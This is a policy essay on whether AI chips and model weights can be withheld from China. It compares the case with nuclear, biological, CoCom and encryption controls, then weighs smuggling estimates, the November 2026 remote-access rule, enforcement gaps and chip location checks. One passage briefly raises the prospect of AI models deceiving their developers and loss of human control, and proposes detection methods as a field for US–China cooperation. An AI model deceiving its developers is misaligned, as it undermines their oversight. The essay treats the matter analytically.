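He concluded that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any item that exporters could withhold. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with few people and minimal technical resources. In his comment *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, says that 13 out of 20 countries built enrichment plants without outside help.

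Enriching uranium for a bomb had become a much smaller task. In a passage quoted by Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp contrasts early enrichment, which used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, with a centrifuge plant that could run on a single diesel generator. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build one that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and might cost as little as $20 million. Acton estimates a few hundred million dollars or more, but he includes the cost of developing the technology and using it on a meaningful scale.

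American officials had foreseen this. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) published a secret 1960 study in which Union Carbide, a contractor, judged that a small hidden plant "would not be too difficult" to build. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist, had developed a simple and reliable centrifuge while a prisoner in the Soviet Union. After his release, the Atomic Energy Commission hired him to rebuild it in Virginia. Using his design, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people had a working cascade within 15 months.

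The United States found it hard to impose secrecy on centrifuge research because the best work was happening abroad. West Germany and the Netherlands were openly developing centrifuges for commercial use, and Brazil had already bought some. One American official warned that classifying American research would be pointless if the Germans continued theirs in public. In 1960, according to the National Security Archive, the Secretary of State and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission began trying to persuade European allies to adopt secrecy and export controls. The technology did become secret, but in the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, stole blueprints from a Dutch plant that belonged to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium. Within a few years Pakistan had a secret enrichment plant. Khan later passed the technology to Iran and North Korea.

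### How much time the controls gained

Kemp's critics can accept most of this history and still defend export controls. Acton thinks the Nuclear Suppliers Group, once it revived in the 1990s, "almost certainly" helped to slow the secret programmes that came to light later. He points out that enrichment has spread much less than Kemp's argument would suggest, with only 14 countries running enrichment plants in 2016. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all relied on designs that Khan had stolen. Even if building a centrifuge from scratch was as easy as Kemp believes, they found theft easier, so secrecy still hindered them.

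Kemp's sample is also limited, because it includes only countries that started centrifuge programmes. A country that gave up the idea because of the expense would not appear in it. He agrees that controls slow the work by forcing states to solve every problem themselves, and that they restrict high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. He also found that Libya's government, and possibly Iraq's, could not manage a research programme, and that the controls added to their difficulties.

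The one rough estimate of the delay comes from Union Carbide, which in 1964 compared countries that knew something of American centrifuge work with countries that did not. It estimated that an advanced industrial country such as Sweden would need eight years without that knowledge and five with it. A less industrial country such as Israel or Brazil would need about nine years without it and seven with it. By these estimates, secrecy would add two or three years. These are a contractor's forecasts, not a record of what happened, but two or three years is about what Amodei hopes to gain from denying China chips.

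This changes how much Kemp's study counts against an AI cut-off. Kemp was arguing against the belief that controls could keep the bomb from most countries for good. Jenkins compares his view to that of Manhattan Project scientists who expected controls to be a temporary hurdle. A temporary hurdle would be enough for Amodei if it lasts long enough to make AI safe and people use the time to do so, but not for anyone who wants China to stay behind indefinitely.

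Kemp argues more broadly that motives explain the spread of nuclear weapons better than technology does. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but didn't go on to build nuclear weapons. Most countries value good relations with the United States and its allies more than a bomb they don't urgently need, and many regard nuclear weapons as disreputable. He therefore wants governments to address the fears and the desire for status that lead states to seek the bomb.

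That should worry supporters of an AI cut-off more than his findings about machines. Few governments want nuclear weapons, but nearly every government and large company wants better AI, mostly for reasons unrelated to war. Nuclear controls had to stop a few determined states while everyone else held back by choice. AI controls would have to work against a country of 1.4 billion people that has made AI a national economic priority.

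### Pathogens and scientific papers

Biology is closer to AI in this respect, since almost all biological research has peaceful aims. The Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries that began in 1985, tries to keep the ingredients of biological and chemical weapons from governments that might want them. Nuclear inspectors mostly have to worry about two materials, whereas *Concluding Observations*, Elisa Harris's comparison of nuclear, biological and information technology, counted more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment under the group's biological controls.

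The lists are long because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and they get longer as synthetic biology makes it possible to alter organisms or build new ones. *Dual Use Threats* (Harris, 2019) describes the mixture of treaties, national rules and scientific codes as a "web of prevention" with gaps. One gap is that the Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but has no inspection body like the IAEA. When governments tried to add on-site inspections, American drug and biotechnology companies opposed them.

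Inspecting fissile material is practical because the amount of each isotope stays the same except inside a reactor. What enters an enrichment plant must equal what comes out as product and waste, so inspectors can take an inventory and look for missing kilograms. They treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough for a possible bomb. This kind of accounting doesn't work for pathogens, because a scientist can take a few cells from a vial and grow as many more as she likes while the vial looks untouched.

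Information is even harder to account for, as governments found in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. In December an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

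One compromise would have been to send the full methods only to researchers with a good reason to see them, but officials could not find a workable way to do it. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in every country where flu is a danger, and then trust all those researchers to keep the methods secret. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the two papers and recommended publishing both.

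The Dutch government instead claimed the power to stop publication through export control. It told Fouchier that he needed a licence under European rules for dual-use technology to send his manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but in 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside without deciding whether scientists need licences for such papers.

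In its introduction to the volume containing Acton's and Harris's studies, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences noted that countries broadly agree on restricting nuclear technology but have no such agreement on biology or information technology. It also reported considerable opposition among biologists to any limits on research findings.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious, in countries of concern such as China. The order also paused federally funded work of this kind in the United States until officials wrote new rules. A funding ban is easy to enforce because the government only has to stop paying. But it can't stop a country that can fund the research itself, and China has a very large research budget. The domestic pause at least reduced the danger from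 American laboratories, which a ban on foreign funding alone would not have done.

The leaks have not led to the disaster that some feared, partly because a recipe is not enough to make a weapon. Harris writes that producing a weapons-grade agent and spreading it effectively remains much harder than people generally believe. The work takes practical skill that scientists learn in the lab and rarely write down. Advice from an AI model could reduce that obstacle, which is one reason the US government gave in 2025 for controlling model weights.

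### Computers for the Soviet bloc

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the closest precedent for withholding chips from a large rival. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used it to keep military and advanced industrial technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, each of which could veto a proposed sale, so the United States could block its allies' exports as well as its own.

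Soviet computing stayed well behind the West's. In the late 1960s the bloc's planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, which had been announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM had already moved on to a new generation. Copying a design that is still being improved tends to leave the copier a generation behind, and supporters of chip controls hope for roughly the same result in China. However, central planning and poor manufacturing would have held Soviet computing back in any case, so the embargo doesn't explain the whole gap.

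Some companies evaded the CoCom embargo when they stood to profit. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold a Soviet shipyard the machinery and controls to mill submarine propellers, after telling their governments that the equipment was simpler than it was. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines. CoCom also had an advantage that Washington lacks today, because its members traded little with the Soviet bloc and had comparatively little business to lose.

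The Soviet Union was behind in computing but still dangerous, because its inferior electronics were good enough for it to build tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

### Encryption

American controls on encryption in the 1990s are the nearest precedent for restricting software. The government classed strong encryption as a munition because it could stop American spies from reading foreign messages. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley used a network of ordinary computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

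Strong encryption spread despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann released a program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters later printed the program's source code as a book, which the rules allowed them to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the software. Foreign companies also sold their own strong encryption products. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that source code could count as protected speech, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The US government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

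The controls were meant to weaken foreigners' security, but they also left Americans less secure after they ended. Many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys for compatibility, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

The US government might face the same legal difficulty if it tried to restrict open-weight models. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, supports limits on powerful open models but warns that such limits raise free speech questions.

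### Comparing AI feature by feature

The precedents suggest six features that make a technology easier or harder to withhold. The table lists chips separately from algorithms and weights because the two groups differ on almost every feature. Its nuclear and biological columns draw mainly on Harris, and the count of toolmakers comes from McGuire.

| Feature | Nuclear | Biological | AI chips | Algorithms and weights |
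|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Few; many pathogens occur in nature | Advanced chips and the machines that make them | None, apart from chips to train and run models |
| Number of suppliers | Fewer than 10 countries for enrichment, reprocessing and reactors | Laboratories and companies in many countries | One dominant designer, one dominant foundry, five main toolmakers | Several leading developers, plus anyone who has a copy |
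| Civilian use | Limited, mainly energy and research | Extensive | Extensive | Almost unlimited |
| Copying cost | High for every kilogram | Low, since cultures grow | Very high | Almost nothing |
| Visibility of a violation | Mixed; material leaves traces, but small centrifuge plants are hard to find | Low | Mixed; big data centres are easy to see, single shipments are not | Very low |
| Agreement on the danger | Broad since 1945 | Broad for weapons, weak for research | Weak | Weak |

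The nuclear comparison fits chips best on scarcity and suppliers, where the United States is in a stronger position than it ever was with centrifuges. About 110 countries can make some of the ordinary components used in nuclear plants, while advanced chips depend on Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories in Taiwan and lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. McGuire says five companies in America, Japan and the Netherlands make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment.

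Kemp's explanation for the spread of centrifuges also applies less well to chips, at least for now. The basic centrifuge has hardly changed since the 1960s, so every country's workshops have had time to catch up with it. Chip factories improve every year, so a country that masters last decade's methods is still behind. This protects the American lead in chips, but it does not necessarily keep a rival far from a dangerous AI capability. The computing power needed for any given capability keeps falling, so a model that a country lacks the chips to build today may need only a tenth as many in about two years. In this respect AI resembles the centrifuge, but a given AI capability is getting easier to reach much faster than the centrifuge did.

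A country can also make up for poor machines with more of them. A plant full of crude centrifuges will eventually enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Similarly, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the podcast's host, Sebastian Mallaby, that combining many weaker chips in a data centre can compensate for a shortage of the best ones. McGuire agrees that the method works but doubts that China can make enough chips to rely on it. The number of chips China can make and smuggle matters more than any historical parallel.

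The comparison with nuclear controls is much weaker on civilian use. A country that can't buy an enrichment plant can still buy reactor fuel, and the NPT could promise everyone peaceful technology because inspectors could track the uranium. Inspectors can count chips too, but a chip used to design medicines can also train a forbidden model, and the training leaves no physical material to measure. Any promise of civilian access has to rest on checks of how people use the chips, like those in the draft treaty against superintelligence.

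Urenco supplies centrifuges to plants in the United States and France as "black boxes", so the operators can enrich uranium without learning how the machines work. Renting out computing power, or selling access to a model through an API, similarly lets customers benefit from a technology without owning it. This barrier is imperfect for AI because customers can distil a model by training another on its outputs, whereas they could learn little about how to build a centrifuge from enriched uranium.

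Almost nothing in the nuclear comparison applies to algorithms and weights. Stealing 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium yields material for about one bomb and leaves a gap in the inventory that the owner may notice, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can copy them any number of times, and the owner still has the original. Keeping unpublished weights secret may work for a while, as it did with centrifuge designs before Khan. Once a developer releases the weights, no government can recall them, just as none could recall PGP or the flu papers.

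Just learning that a technology works can help a rival. When General Electric and Hitachi sought a licence for a new laser enrichment plant, Acton asked whether commercial success would encourage other countries to try the same method, even if every detail stayed secret. American regulators granted the licence in 2012 without assessing that risk. An AI company that announces a new capability likewise tells its competitors that the capability is achievable and worth paying for.

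A rival's supply of chips limits what it can do with stolen or published weights. The encryption program PGP ran on an ordinary computer, but serving a frontier model to millions of users, or using thousands of copies for AI research, takes a great deal of hardware. Chip controls could therefore slow a government that wanted to use a stolen model on a large scale, but they would do much less to stop a small group that needed only one copy for an attack.

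The last row of the table may be the most important. Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced almost everyone that nuclear weapons were dangerous before most countries could build any. AI has had no comparable event, and governments disagree about whether loss of control is a serious prospect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who think an AI agreement like the NPT is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" would mean and see some benefit in holding back.

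Nuclear controls also benefited from cooperation between the two main rivals. The United States failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, and the NPT came about after both had it and wanted to stop others from getting it. Acton notes that the superpowers pressured reluctant allies into giving up nuclear weapons. The nuclear record therefore supports the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* to keep AI from terrorists and rogue states more than it supports Amodei's plan to keep it from China.

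Mallaby draws the same lesson and suggests that Washington could have asked China in 2022 to help control the spread of AI, instead of cutting off its chip supply. McGuire says that the Biden administration considered this and rejected it. Officials thought they could get a lasting lead, and that this would be far less risky than sharing control with China. They also believed that Beijing saw arms control as a trick that had helped America win the Cold War. Mallaby, who had just visited China, found researchers and executives there more interested in keeping AI under human control than this suggests.

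McGuire does see room for narrower cooperation. During the Cold War, he says, American and Soviet officials quietly worked together on permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. Each side was safer if the other's weapons were hard to steal or misuse. An equivalent for AI might be a method for securing a model's weights or detecting when a model deceives its developers. The United States could share such a method with China while still refusing to sell it chips, provided the method did not also help China build stronger models.

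## Whether chips and computing power can be kept from a rival

Most proposals to cut off a rival rely on controlling chips, because very few companies can make the best ones. Someone also has to ship, install and power them, and a developer needs thousands at once to train a frontier model. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Fifty-six chips might help a weapons laboratory with its simulations, but they are far too few to train a frontier model.

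Chipmaking machines are even easier to control. ASML sells only a few dozen of its most advanced lithography machines a year. Each weighs more than 150 tonnes, and the company has never delivered one to China. CFR credits American and allied controls on such equipment with holding SMIC, China's leading foundry, at the 7-nanometre generation. Nvidia, by contrast, ships millions of chips, which pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies in many countries, so there are far more opportunities to divert them.

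### How many chips have leaked

Researchers estimate the number of smuggled chips either from chips that go missing from legitimate supply chains or from chips that turn up for sale in China, because they can't count them directly. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, drew heavily on data from Chinese sellers. They found 132 listings for restricted chips on three online marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per listing for whole servers and 400 for separate cards. Grunewald and Fist write that this implies a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but that the data are patchy and probably unreliable (CNAS 2025).

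Grunewald and Fist used this and other public reporting in a probabilistic model. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives their range for 2024 as 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled to China. Their central estimate was about 140,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China. The first started with every alleged case the research group could find in indictments and news reports. These came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, counting each chip by its computing power relative to one H100. Epoch reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell,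 which gave about 700,000. Blending the two results gave a central estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling investigators detect. Epoch guessed 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80%. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents did reach China, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%.

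By Epoch's figures, China had also obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. Smuggled chips would therefore have provided about a third of its AI computing power in the central estimate, a fifth at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
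| Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The CNAS, Zakaria and Epoch estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch modelled its count of Chinese sellers on the CNAS method. An error in CNAS's assumptions about sellers would affect all three.

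In November 2026, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis published a larger figure. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure excludes the weaker chips Nvidia designed to comply with the American rules. It comes from a model, sold to subscribers, that tracks where AI chips are made and where they go.

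Converting SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts into a number of chips requires an assumption about how much power each chip needs. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* put the number at as many as 1.5 million, which works out to one kilowatt per chip. If the 1.5 gigawatts also has to power the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, each chip needs roughly 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, and the number falls to between 750,000 and 1.1 million. Many of these would be newer chips more than twice as fast as an H100. SemiAnalysis's figure is therefore well above Epoch's central estimate, though it also covers most of 2026.

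Outsiders can't check the model, but SemiAnalysis has also pointed to public trade statistics. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. Part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. A Taiwanese server that goes to China through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

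The prices are stronger evidence. The goods coming through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is the price of an AI server and far more than that of an ordinary one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found a similar discrepancy in trade data for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

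This is strong evidence of large-scale smuggling, but the exact amount remains uncertain. Export controls can still limit how many chips China gets, even if some are smuggled in. Epoch notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, so a Chinese company with a fixed budget gets between half and two thirds as many. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million that November, which suggests that supply was tightening.

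### The largest cases

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a large server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China. They alleged that he and others had diverted $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. According to the indictment, most of the front company's orders went to China, including $510 million of servers in April and May 2025. No court has yet tested these claims. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

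*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites reports that a Bangkok company called OBON received the servers. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres together have a few hundred. A supplier who asked where the customer planned to run them would have had good reason to stop the sale.

Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose links to Jensen Huang led to his resignation from Nvidia, is a less clear case. According to Grunewald, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators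 that Nvidia said it had visited denied having any of Megaspeed's servers.

Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even if none were smuggled, Nvidia, the largest chip company in the world, had trouble locating 50,000 chips it had made when a government asked it to.

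Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of alleged cases. Their true share is probably lower, because investigators and journalists are more likely to notice huge orders than small ones. But the concentration is encouraging for anyone who mainly fears frontier training, because diverting enough chips for a frontier cluster seems to depend on a few enormous customers, whom suppliers can investigate before they sell. Grunewald observes that in most known cases, an obscure company ordered far more chips than its business seemed to need.

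But checks at the time of sale have limits. In November 2026, one of Nvidia's best systems, a rack that holds 72 chips, turned up in Shanghai. According to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026), Gigabyte, the manufacturer, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia under licence in late 2025. Nobody has confirmed how it got from there to China.

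### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company had little need to smuggle chips, because it could rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. SemiAnalysis counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia alone in early 2025, some of it for Chinese customers. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the computing power available to China. If so, a cut-off cannot work well unless it also covers rented chips.

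The gap came from how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) interpreted its own powers. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the bureau decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre could therefore let Chinese customers use chips that nobody could legally ship to them.

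BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, leaves that interpretation partly in place and controls the chips instead. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries count as belonging to their ultimate parent. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. BIS will review applications case by case.

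"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the score that determines which chips need a licence. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A B200, from the next generation, scores about 36,000, so about 330 would reach it.

This limit is low by frontier standards, but it still allows substantial training. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 with slower connections. At that rate, 760 chips could repeat that training in five months. A Chinese company that wanted the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would need more than 130 data centres just below the threshold. It could not easily combine them for one training run, because the rule counts data centres together if they share work over a network. Splitting up the chips is more practical for running finished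 models, since each site can run its own copy independently.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion unusually likely. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that the rule also exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. Someone will have to check that a large cluster said to be running such a system is not training a language model.

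### Early effects and legal doubts

The industry reacted quickly. Nanos and his co-authors relay a report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers the customers had already ordered, some data centres with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips, and banks put loans on hold. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of research by the firm of that name, put the value of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion.

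Downing reported on 9 November that Nvidia, before the rule appeared, had begun requiring its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their rentals for customers outside China. It is too early to say how much computing power Chinese developers have lost. Data centres that already served them have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and some of the cancelled business may return under other names.

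That deadline is legally awkward because the chips were exported lawfully and left American control long ago. Under the rule, a data centre without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which threatens its supply of new chips but does not directly ban the service. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about the legal status of such earlier deployments "contestable". CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department skipped the usual notice-and-comment period, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

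The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the doubt by giving the bureau explicit authority over remote use. The House of Representatives has passed it, but the Senate had not done so by early December 2026. The Act could also cover data centres inside the United States. Nanos and his co-authors point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in America and use it from China, because no chips are exported.

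### The case for letting China rent

SemiAnalysis supports some restrictions on China but considers remote access to chips a poor target for them. Patel and his co-authors argue that when Chinese developers rent chips abroad, American companies earn the profits, and the US government can see what the developers are doing and cut them off almost instantly. A ban on these rentals gives those developers more reason to use Chinese chips.

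The claim about visibility was doubtful under the old system. Washington had little visibility through Megaspeed, a company renting out computing power whose executive it suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government can't know how China uses American computing power without rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. The power to cut customers off is also of little use if nobody knows who they are or what they are training.

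Rhodium Group describes a version that would meet this objection, in which Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips only from large American cloud providers. The November rule could develop in that direction, because officials can grant licences to data centres they trust and refuse the rest. For someone worried about loss of control, this might be better than a complete ban. Washington could require providers to report very large training runs, but it cannot inspect a cluster of Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. The arrangement would work only if officials were prepared to refuse a run they considered dangerous, and the rule gives them no safety standard for judging one.

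### Who enforces the rules

BIS is small for this job. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million to oversee every kind of civilian product with military uses, from machine tools to viruses. Megaspeed alone spent at least 24 times that budget on Nvidia hardware. In 2025 a single American export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the budget by about 23% for 2026, to about $235 million, but that still leaves few people to visit warehouses.

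The problems with Megaspeed came partly from delay, not only from money. AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), a news digest, dates the start of the Commerce Department's investigation to 2024. American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection.

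According to reports cited by Rhodium Group, Commerce paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau, then held up the listing for months while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed for it. The listing came two weeks after the scandal over Jensen Huang broke. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion without alleging that any occurred. The government could have acted on that standard much earlier.

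The remote-access rule reflects the same conflict. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, as the bureau stated in its own press release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The officials who must now decide on the licences work for the department that other agencies had just overruled.

US policy has also reversed repeatedly. Washington abandoned the Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it, and allowed H200 sales after years of tightening controls. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, then lifted the restriction in July. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between those two decisions. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when Washington lifted the restriction,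 but China then limited H20 imports and legal sales did not resume. Epoch considers it unclear whether smuggling picked up again. Legal sales might reduce smuggling, but only if Beijing also permits them, and they would give buyers much of what they wanted.

These reversals also weaken enforcement. A server maker that spends heavily on checking its customers loses business to competitors that don't, and it can justify the cost only if it expects the rules to last. A Chinese developer can rent enough computing power or smuggle in enough chips to get by until the rules change again.

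### Allies and intermediaries

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some goods made abroad, but American officials can't easily inspect a warehouse in Johor, Malaysia, or oversee the servicing of Dutch machines. To restrict chipmaking equipment, the United States depends mainly on the Netherlands and Japan, which agreed in early 2023 to limit sales and introduced their own controls later that year. Those controls did not match the American ones exactly, and toolmakers could still sell China many older machines, along with parts and maintenance. Companies in all three countries have good reason to resist further limits, because China has been one of their largest markets.

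Patel and his co-authors prefer the MATCH Act to restrictions on renting. The act, still a bill in early December 2026, would press allies to match America's equipment controls and would apply American rules to their companies if they refused. Equipment is the easiest point of control because there are few machines and few makers. But forcing allies to comply could encourage them to replace the American parts in their products, which would reduce the United States' legal power over the machines.

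Southeast Asian governments want data centres, and most of the chips that pass through their ports do so legally under local law. Singapore has used its ordinary fraud law to prosecute people accused of lying to suppliers about where servers were going. The chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia partner in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for anyone re-exporting American AI chips. Such laws matter because nobody in China has any reason to look for restricted chips once they cross the border. Selling them there is legal, as Epoch AI notes.

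The November rule is harsher on these governments. The bureau says it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export-control system. This may well make Malaysia more diligent. It also treats partners similarly to the Diffusion Rule, which the same administration had criticised for that treatment.

### Rare earths and retaliation

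China can retaliate against chip controls, and its retaliation works faster than the controls do. A chip cut-off takes months or years to hold back a rival's models, but a carmaker that runs out of magnets has to stop production almost at once. In December 2024, a day after a new round of American chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, optics and ammunition. The following April, it began to require export licences for rare earths, and in May a shortage of rare-earth magnets forced Ford to stop production at a Chicago factory for a week.

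In September 2025 the US government extended the Entity List, its export blacklist, to any company at least half owned by a listed one. The change was meant to close a long-standing loophole that lets a listed firm keep buying through a new subsidiary. Ten days later China announced much broader rare earth controls, covering even some goods that foreign factories make with Chinese material. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, the United States suspended its new rule, a useful enforcement tool, in exchange for China suspending its mineral controls, both initially for a year.

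Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to be one reason Washington won't commit fully to enforcement. New mines and refineries outside China would reduce this pressure, but they take years to build. Until then, American officials will probably enforce the chip rules only as strictly as they think Beijing will tolerate. This is a serious weakness in Amodei's plan, which depends on strict enforcement over the next few years.

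### Checking where chips are

Audits like Nvidia's would be much easier if a chip's location could be verified remotely. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip replies using a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

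Timing a chip's reply limits how far away it can be, because a smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and answers from another machine, or if the chip stops replying. Slow networks will also make some chips that haven't been smuggled look further away than they are. But if 50,000 chips stopped replying, their supplier would know within days to send an inspector, instead of finding out in an audit two years later.

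Nvidia developed optional software of this kind in late 2025, and Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that the company was stepping up its tracking of chips in Southeast Asia. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and "backdoor" risks in the H20, so compulsory checks might also deter some legal Chinese buyers. That would matter little to supporters of denial, but more to those who want China to stay dependent on American chips.

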